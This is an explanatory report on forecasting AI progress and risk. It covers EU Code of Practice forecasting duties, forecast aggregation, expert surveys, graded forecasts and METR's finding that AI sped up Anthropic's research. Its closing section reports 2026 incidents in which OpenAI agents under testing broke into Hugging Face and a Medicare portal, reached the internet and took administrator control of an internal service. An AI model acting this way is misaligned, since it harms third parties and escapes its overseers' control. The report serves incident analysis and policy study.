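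A model with a 167-hour horizon would still fail half of its month-long tasks. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the result might not carry over to laboratory work. The developer would also need a threat model to work out what a criminal could do with the model.

Numbers in a framework can go out of date quickly. METR's August 2025 template includes an example tier for models that can complete machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours. Six months later, a model had a 12-hour horizon on METR's general tasks. The two measures differ, so this doesn't prove that the model had reached the tier. But the Code requires at least one tier that the developer's model has not reached, so a developer that had copied this one might soon have needed another.

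### Europe's duty to forecast

Measure 1.1 of the Code makes this kind of forecasting a regular task. For each risk with defined tiers, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may also use aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates produced with other developers. After release, they must make their best efforts to gather information that would improve these estimates.

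Under Measure 4.2, a developer that can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable must take measures to keep it acceptable before going further. This gives the developer a reason to forecast a late date, because forecasting next spring may oblige it to act now, while forecasting 2029 probably doesn't. Having to explain the estimate limits this temptation, since the European Commission's AI Office can compare the explanation with those from rival developers.

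The companies that signed the Code meet the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. At its third meeting, on 27 March 2026, they discussed how to forecast when models will reach more dangerous levels of capability. They considered combining the companies' estimates into a single view of the industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. One proposal is to collect forecasts twice a year and anonymise them.

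The AI Office doesn't seem to have announced a decision on the proposal. The taskforce met again on 17 July, and CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* lists monitoring after release, copyright and "marginal-risk clauses" among the topics, but not forecasting. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), a German account of the AI Office's 3 August report, doesn't include forecasting among its main points either.

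Marginal-risk clauses still matter for forecasting. They let a developer reconsider its safeguards when a competitor releases a capable but possibly unsafe model. The AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate safeguards. If companies learned from a shared forecast that a rival would probably cross a tier within months, some might prepare to use such a clause, even though the forecast was meant to help everyone prepare defences.

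Forecasting twice a year may also be too infrequent. If time horizons double every 89 days, they quadruple between forecasts. If they double every seven months, they grow by about 80%, which is easier to keep up with. A fixed schedule would work better if companies also had to update their forecasts whenever a test result surprised them.

### What an anonymised average hides

Suppose five developers each estimate their own chance of crossing the next tier within a year. Their answers are 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%.

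The median, or middle answer, is 20%. Forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds instead, which takes every answer into account. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). This gives 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.667 and 4.
2. Multiply the five numbers and take the fifth root, which gives 0.33.
3. Convert back into a probability: 0.33 / 1.33 = 25%.

Neither figure is a sensible summary here, because each developer has forecast its own progress rather than the same event. A hospital worried about attacks needs to know how likely it is that at least one of the five will cross the tier. That chance is at least 80%, because one developer alone has an 80% chance. If the five outcomes are independent, it is 1 − (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2), or about 92%. Developers use similar methods and hardware, so their successes probably tend to come together, which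 would put the chance somewhere between 80% and 92%.

The difference could easily change a decision. The $50 million defence in the earlier example was worthwhile only if the chance of an attack was above 50%. If crossing the tier made an attack certain, a hospital network would reject the defence after reading "25%" and go ahead with it after reading "at least 80%".

Averaging also hides differences in what each company is predicting. Measure 1.1 asks each developer about the next tier for its own models, and developers define their own tiers. The company at 80% might be far ahead of the others, or about to reach a level they passed last year. An average of the five answers would then combine a warning about a new danger with routine news about an old one. The AI Office could avoid this by asking every signatory about the same fixed ability, such as taking over a standard hospital network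 in half of all attempts.

Anonymity makes a company more likely to admit to an 80% chance, because the admission won't appear in a newspaper under its name. But anonymity is hard to achieve in such a small industry. The drafters of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In the example, the simple average is 31%, so a developer that had answered 5% could work out that the other four averaged 37.5%. If the published average rose sharply just after one company had finished a large training run, its rivals could probably guess that this company had raised its estimate.

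Signatories must give the AI Office their frameworks, including these estimates, so it doesn't have to rely on an anonymised average. It can see which company expects to cross a tier and ask whether that company's safeguards will be ready. It could then publish the chance that at least one company will cross, without naming any. That figure would be more useful to the public than the median and would reveal less about each company than a list of five numbers.

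This work needs staff with time to do it. The Code's drafters complained in their July 2025 statement that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow advances in frontier AI and think about what they meant for the office's work. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI.

The Commission has since filled part of this gap. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI Office presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to its Advisory Forum. The forum has one commercial and one non-commercial co-chair. The Commission also appointed a separate Scientific Panel in June, which can alert the office to systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel is still deciding what its first work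 should cover in areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Its members are outside experts, though, while the drafters wanted permanent staff.

### Asking 272 experts

Companies' forecasts cover their own models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 to compare the dangers of AI as a whole. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's reasons, and can then change their ratings. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most famous person on the panel, and exchanging reasons helps resolve disagreements caused only by misunderstanding a question.

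The experts assessed 24 risks over the five years to late 2030 under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For each risk in their field, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage to civilisation that is hard to quantify, such as the global collapse of democracy.

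The table shows the average chance of a catastrophe for the five risks that the experts rated most severe under business as usual.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

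Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from a race fell by more than half, which suggests the experts thought ordinary policies could reduce the risk from competition. But Saeri and colleagues caution that higher risks had more room to fall. They also described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined a strict licensing law and another a few voluntary standards.

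Adding these percentages up would not give the overall chance of a catastrophe, which depends on how the risks are related. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% with independent risks, but only 10% if they always happened together. The experts didn't estimate this combined chance. Many of the risks overlap. For example, a model that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

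The definition of a catastrophe also makes the figures hard to interpret. A loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold than 1 million deaths, so an expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack and one who expected a pandemic could have given the same answer. The scale may also have a gap, because the paper describes the "severe" level as ending at a loss of $10 billion and the catastrophic level as starting at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to these definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. They compare their results with earlier forecasting tournaments, which estimated chances of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those estimates were for events that kill around 800 million people.

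The study is therefore better for ranking the risks than for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Even in the ranking, the top five risks are nearly tied, with average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The ranking also depends on what the experts were asked. Excessive reliance on AI ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list.

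The experts held developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for nearly all the risks, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the affected public the most vulnerable, but only minimally or moderately responsible. Saeri and colleagues point out that people also depend on engineers and regulators for safe aircraft and medicines, but that those industries have mandatory standards and liability rules to make the responsible parties act. Comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

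### Panels, reviews and stories

A Delphi study gives a detailed picture of opinion at one time. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, instead repeatedly surveys a standing panel of AI experts, alongside "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Repeated surveys show how opinions change as new models appear. When questions have clear answers and deadlines, researchers can also check who was right, which is harder with a general rating of severity.

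The second International AI Safety Report (2026), by Bengio and colleagues, reviews evidence and does not give a single forecast. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to the report's announcement. The experts considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could level off, slow down, continue steadily or speed up dramatically, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

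That range reflects real uncertainty, but it is hard to plan with. A hospital manager who reads that progress might stop or might accelerate still doesn't know whether to buy new equipment this year. The review is more useful as a shared account of what is already known, which governments can accept even if they disagree about the future. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results can't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, so forecasts based on test scores need care.

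Scenario writers describe possible futures in detail. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, follows a fictional AI company over several years and has two endings, one in which the AI race continues and one in which it slows. This level of detail can expose problems that a survey would miss. Survey respondents might estimate the chance that AI automates AI research, but a scenario writer has to decide who at the company would notice first, what they would tell the government, and whether the government would understand.

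The details also make a scenario easier to believe but less likely to come true. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 12% chance of happening. Readers should therefore treat a scenario as a rehearsal. A company could take one scene, such as the theft of its most capable model, and check whether its staff would know whom to call. The exercise would be worthwhile even if the rest of the story never happened.

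These methods work best together. A scenario writer can suggest a danger, a panel can estimate when AI will have the ability that danger requires, and a developer can build a test for that ability. The panel can then use the test results to correct its estimate, if the developer discloses them.

### What developers may tell each other

Developers can share some warnings through their industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 its member companies agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Reporting a new way to get round safeguards is fairly uncontroversial, because every member wants to stop it and the report reveals little about anyone's products.

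A forecast is more sensitive, because a developer that tells a rival its next model will probably cross a cyber threshold in March also reveals roughly when that model will be ready and how good it will be. Competition authorities worry about rivals who exchange future plans, because this can help them avoid competing. An agreement to delay dangerous models could look much like one to keep new products off the market, even if the companies made it for safety reasons.

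Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September 2026 for a narrow exemption from American antitrust law so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He worries that the few companies at the frontier would use coordination to protect their lead.

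Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because the leading companies would gain commercially from rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow. But customers have much more to fear from developers meeting privately to agree on release dates than from developers sending forecasts to a regulator. If the regulator publishes only the chance that at least one developer will cross a tier, developers learn little that would help them divide up the market. Fladgate also reports a proposal by Elon Musk that competing developers test one another's models before release. This would provide skilled testers, but it would show rivals exactly how capable each model was, so an independent evaluator seems a better choice.

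The Code's signatories recognise the value of sharing test methods and of agreements to share information about risks, as long as these comply with EU law, including competition law. The Code therefore gives companies some encouragement to pool their forecasts, but it does not exempt them from the law if they share too much.

### Who is left out?

Any forecast that combines the estimates of the Code's signatories leaves out developers that haven't signed, and one of those might be the first to cross a tier. The "at least one" calculation therefore gives only a minimum for the world as a whole. Outside forecasters can partly correct for this by estimating every developer's progress, but they have less information about each.

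The expert exercises also draw on overlapping groups of people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, the chair and vice-chair of the EU's Scientific Panel, co-authored the Delphi study, and many of its authors were also participants. This overlap is understandable in a young field and doesn't make their judgements wrong, but it makes agreement between two such groups weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions separately.

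The Delphi experts rated the vulnerability of users and the public, but the people they considered most vulnerable had no comparable part in the study. The Code lists interviews with lay people, surveys and community consultations among the ways to gather information about a risk, but a developer can choose other methods from the list, such as web searches and expert panels. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, fewer than 10% of people use AI, according to the International AI Safety Report, so developers receive less feedback from those regions. People there can still be harmed by a cyberattack or a pandemic that someone else's use of AI made possible.

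A forecast of harm depends on how well people can defend themselves as well as on when a model will reach a technical threshold. Most members of the public can't forecast the threshold, but they often know more about their own defenses than AI experts do. A hospital's IT manager, for example, might know that the scanners run on outdated software and that replacing it takes five months. A developer needs that figure to work out how early it has to warn hospitals.

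## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Forecasters have predicted AI's test scores fairly well a year ahead. They have done worse at predicting its effects on the world, and in 2026 many underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Some of their forecasts predicted faster change than occurred, and others predicted slower change.

Several published forecasts are now old enough to check. Starting in December 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports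 on a late-2025 survey of its standing panel. The oldest forecast in the table is a 2021 blog post by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews that post. The newest forecast is in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Forecaster and date | Question | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | When AI first beats people at the board game Diplomacy | 2025 | Late 2022 | About 3 years too late |
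| Kokotajlo, 2021 | When the US restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 | About 18 months too late |
| AI Digest survey, from December 2024 | FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Under 1 point too low |
| Same | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Same | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
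| Same | Cybench (hacking competitions), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Same | OpenAI raises its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risk to "high" | 30% chance | It did | Said "probably not" |
| Same | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low by almost half |
| Same | Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | Three times too high |
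| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10 points too high |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | When a leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 months too early |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | At least 19 points too low |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | AI speeds up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026 | Under 4% chance | About 1.7 times, on one estimate | Said "very unlikely" |

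### Too fast and too slow

Some of the good results are partly luck. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast combines answers from two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, people who answered before the announcement had a median forecast about 30% below the eventual result, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high.

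The error on Cybench is easier to explain. Many respondents gave general reasons why the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated AI progress, and its forecast looks even further off. Its median expert expected a score of 33% only by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. However, a reader of the institute's article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two correct answers and 33% is five. The best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The institute had found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

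*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. Its authors estimated in early 2026 that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, so a year of the story would take about 18 months. The estimate depends on how they weighted the predictions. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, while weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. They preferred the lower figure, which counts in their favour because they were grading their own forecast.

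Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) did not expect every date in *AI 2027* to match reality. They later added a note saying that 2027 was their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and that their median dates were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

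AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The August update moved the team's dates slightly earlier again.

### The surprise of November 2026

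On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of a combined benchmark index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast on its own.

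Doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in how fast researchers work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to become two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the algorithmic speedup.

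Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Eleven months earlier, acceleration had been one of the measures on which reality was behind the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given such a result less than a 4% chance. They all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI system will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

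The forecasters were probably wrong, but they are scored against an estimate. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, AI's share would be about 1.24, within Greenblatt's range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate well. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which fits Cotra's calculation. But METR (2026) had warned in May that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to surveys like this.

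The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the fast forecasts are still badly wrong. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. The models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and those in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long. Naam adds that Anthropic sped up partly because it was catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists who attribute much of the acceleration to greater spending on computing and other inputs.

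Some of this gap was predictable, because METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four to explain. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt puts the gap between METR's tasks and typical internal ones at only two or three times, though for tasks that a model completes half the time. He also says he was wrong to expect that AI would manage tasks only about four times as long when the results were easy to check, and now thinks the figure is around 20.

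METR and Naam can both be right. A model that fails many long tasks can still greatly speed up research if people check its work and let it try again. METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from researchers using AI as an assistant. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence against forecasts of how long AI can work alone, but weaker evidence against forecasts of how fast AI will progress.

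### Why harm is harder to score than a benchmark

Anyone can check a benchmark forecast because it specifies a test, a date and a number, but the result can still be unclear. OSWorld's organisers keep changing its tasks, and FrontierMath scores depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3, while Epoch AI measured at most 18.7%.

Forecasts of harm are harder to check. Suppose someone predicts that criminals will use AI to shut down a hospital in 2027. If a hospital does shut down, investigators may be unable to tell how much the AI helped. If none does, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have prompted hospitals to replace their old software in time, and it can be hard to tell which.

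The AI Digest survey avoided this by asking whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, which gives a clear answer but measures a company's decision instead of any harm. Three of these questions can be scored. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better:

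- cybersecurity: (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16
- autonomy: (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12
- weapons: (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have earned. Three questions are too few to show that the respondents had no skill, and they did clearly better on most of the benchmarks. On weapons, many of them correctly argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats, but they did not expect it to give useful help to people with only basic training.

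Claims about alignment are even harder to grade. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade the statement "the model was aligned" until something goes seriously wrong.

### Why a rare catastrophe gives almost no feedback

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Some of AI Digest's respondents gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The share of ranges that did varied by question, from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Across all seven questions, about 702 of 906 ranges (77%) contained the answer. This is close to 80%, but it is weaker evidence of good calibration than 906 independent forecasts would be, because the ranges covered only seven outcomes.

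Forecasts of catastrophes are hard to check because there may be no events to compare them with. Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophe estimates in their Delphi study summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and the first gives a catastrophe a 10% chance in five years while the second gives it 1%. The first therefore gives a 90% chance that the five years will pass without the catastrophe, and the second gives 99%. If they do, you should trust the second slightly more, at about 52% to 48%. It would take more than 150 years without the catastrophe to favour the second by 20 to 1, and AI would have changed greatly long before then. You would learn much more about which forecaster to trust if the catastrophe happened, but it would be too late to use what you learned.

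Forecasters can get faster feedback by predicting events that should come before a catastrophe, such as a model passing a capability threshold or escaping its test environment. This works only if developers disclose those events. Even then, a good record of predicting them wouldn't prove that someone can judge how likely a dangerous capability is to lead to mass casualties.

### Do forecasters share their mistakes?

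Pooling forecasts helps most when people make different mistakes. Suppose three people forecast the $30.4 billion revenue figure. If they say $20 billion, $28 billion and $42 billion, their individual errors average $8.1 billion, but the average of their forecasts is $30 billion, which is only $0.4 billion too low. If they say $10 billion, $16 billion and $22 billion, all three are too low, and the average forecast is off by $14.4 billion, the same as their average individual error.

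Adding more forecasters doesn't remove the errors they share. If 25 forecasters each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 2 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of 7.2 points, and even a million forecasters would not get it below 7.

AI forecasters share sources, so one bad source can seriously distort several forecasts. According to a retrospective quoted in the same LessWrong discussion, an earlier forecast by Cotra took its estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from a single paper. The forecast used 30% a year, but the retrospective puts the true figure at about 200%, and anyone who relied on the forecast would have repeated the error. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243.

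The best forecasters sometimes make the same errors as the crowd. Cotra came third of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey, but according to her blog, Planned Obsolescence, her revenue forecast was also much too low. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, Paul Christiano and others revised their forecast dates after reading the same METR report. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, these new forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction.

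The evidence that pooling forecasts helps is decent but indirect. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that 86% of the winning AI programs in one forecasting tournament combined several forecasts, and that most other research it covered recommends doing so. The tournament result may not apply to human forecasters, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the losing programs also combined forecasts. A Delphi study can reduce deference and misunderstandings among panelists, but it can't supply evidence that none of them has.

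A regulator that wants to learn from a panel should recruit people who use different data, because different opinions about the long term may not be enough. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected this later.

### Forecasters with something to gain

Developers can attract investors by forecasting that they will soon build extremely powerful AI, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR investigated it. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6% and criticised the company for making no intermediate predictions that anyone could check sooner. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark moved his expected date for AI that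 can fully improve itself from 2028 to 2027. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), he relied partly on a new test of research judgement with only eight tasks.

A forecast can be accurate even if the forecaster gains from it. Mowshowitz points out that the companies had been reporting faster progress for some time, and that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Outsiders who discounted these claims as marketing were more surprised than those who believed them. The best remedy is to ask companies for dated, numerical forecasts and check them against what happens. Companies would find it awkward to revise such forecasts quietly, and the public could see whether the errors tended to favour the companies.

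Published scenarios might also speed up the race they describe. A reader of *AI 2027* could conclude that the first company to automate its research wins everything, a belief of the kind Emery-Xu and colleagues warned about. Kokotajlo and colleagues state in the scenario that it is not a recommendation, and they wrote a second ending in which the race slows down. They also note that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted artificial general intelligence within five years, so the companies hardly needed to get the idea from the scenario. This reply is persuasive about the companies but less so about governments and investors, who may have had less detailed ideas beforehand.

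Forecasters can reduce the risk by publishing when something might happen without explaining how to achieve it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish used similar reasoning to defend the redactions in METR's report, saying that revealing what drove the acceleration could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Other forecasters will also find it harder to learn why they were wrong.

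A forecast can also appear wrong because it helped slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues use their new dates to argue for an industry-wide pause. If companies did pause, AI might not surpass the best researchers in 2027, but that wouldn't show the forecast was wrong, because it assumed no pause.

### How accurate does a safety decision need to be?

A forecast only has to be accurate enough to get the decision right. Suppose that a developer can build stronger security this year or wait until next year. If it builds now and the danger doesn't arrive in the meantime, it has wasted $20 million. If it waits and the danger does arrive, it can expect $200 million of damage. Building now is worthwhile if the probability p satisfies

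p × 200 > (1 − p) × 20

which means a chance above 9%. A forecaster who says 20% when the right answer is 60% has made a large error, but the developer builds the security either way. One who says 4% when the right answer is 12% has made a much smaller error, and the developer wrongly waits. The August model's figure of under 4% for AI-driven acceleration is an error of the second kind, if a developer had been using it to decide on safeguards against automated research.

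A developer can use the same reasoning to choose which date to prepare for. If being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early, it should be ready by the date that has a 10% chance of being too late, the earliest of the three dates requested in METR's template. The median date is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

If a $20 million precaution would prevent $2 billion of damage, a 1% chance of that damage is enough to justify it. No forecaster has a track record showing that they can tell a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe from a 2% chance. When a precaution is cheap and the possible harm is very large, developers should therefore rely less on the forecast and more on what the precaution costs.

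The case for an expensive precaution, such as delaying a model by a year, depends much more on the forecast. But Kokotajlo's expectations changed so much between August and November that a decision based on them could change every quarter. A developer would do better to tie the delay to a test result, as with a capability threshold.

Warnings can come late. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, nearly four months passed before METR published this view, a third of the time needed for a safeguard that takes a year to build. The opposite mistake is to spend everything on 2027 and have nothing left if the danger comes later. Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's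 No Time* that a good plan has to work in both cases. For the developer in this example, that means building the $20 million security measures now and keeping enough money and staff to maintain them for several years.

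## What did the incidents of 2026 show about disclosure?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were training or testing accessed external computer systems without permission. Five of these cases became widely known, and in four of them someone other than the developer told the public first. Sometimes the developer didn't know what its agents had done, sometimes it knew but waited to disclose it, and in Australia a government agency was slow to read the warning.

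### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company said that an AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but that it didn't know which model the system used.

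At first, OpenAI also didn't know that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they told Hugging Face. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

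OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find out. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI lists several signals, including these:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
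- On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know the message board existed, although other staff had noticed it twice. This resembles the structural secrecy that Barkett and colleagues describe. A duty to report to the state would have helped little at that point, because the people who would have filed the report didn't know what had happened.

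### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The portal stayed online for another 88 days.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. It waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency took five more days to confirm the flaw and shut down the portal.

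OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay after the discovery, but the Australian side also had problems. OpenAI sent its warning to an address meant for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency then rated the incident "low" in impact. This was reasonable for an old portal full of statistics, but the case mattered because an AI agent had broken in without being told to, and the rating didn't reflect that. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only on 19 September, after a ministerial adviser pointed out that "we will get asked when they were advised". A reporting rule evidently needs to name the right recipient as well as set a deadline.

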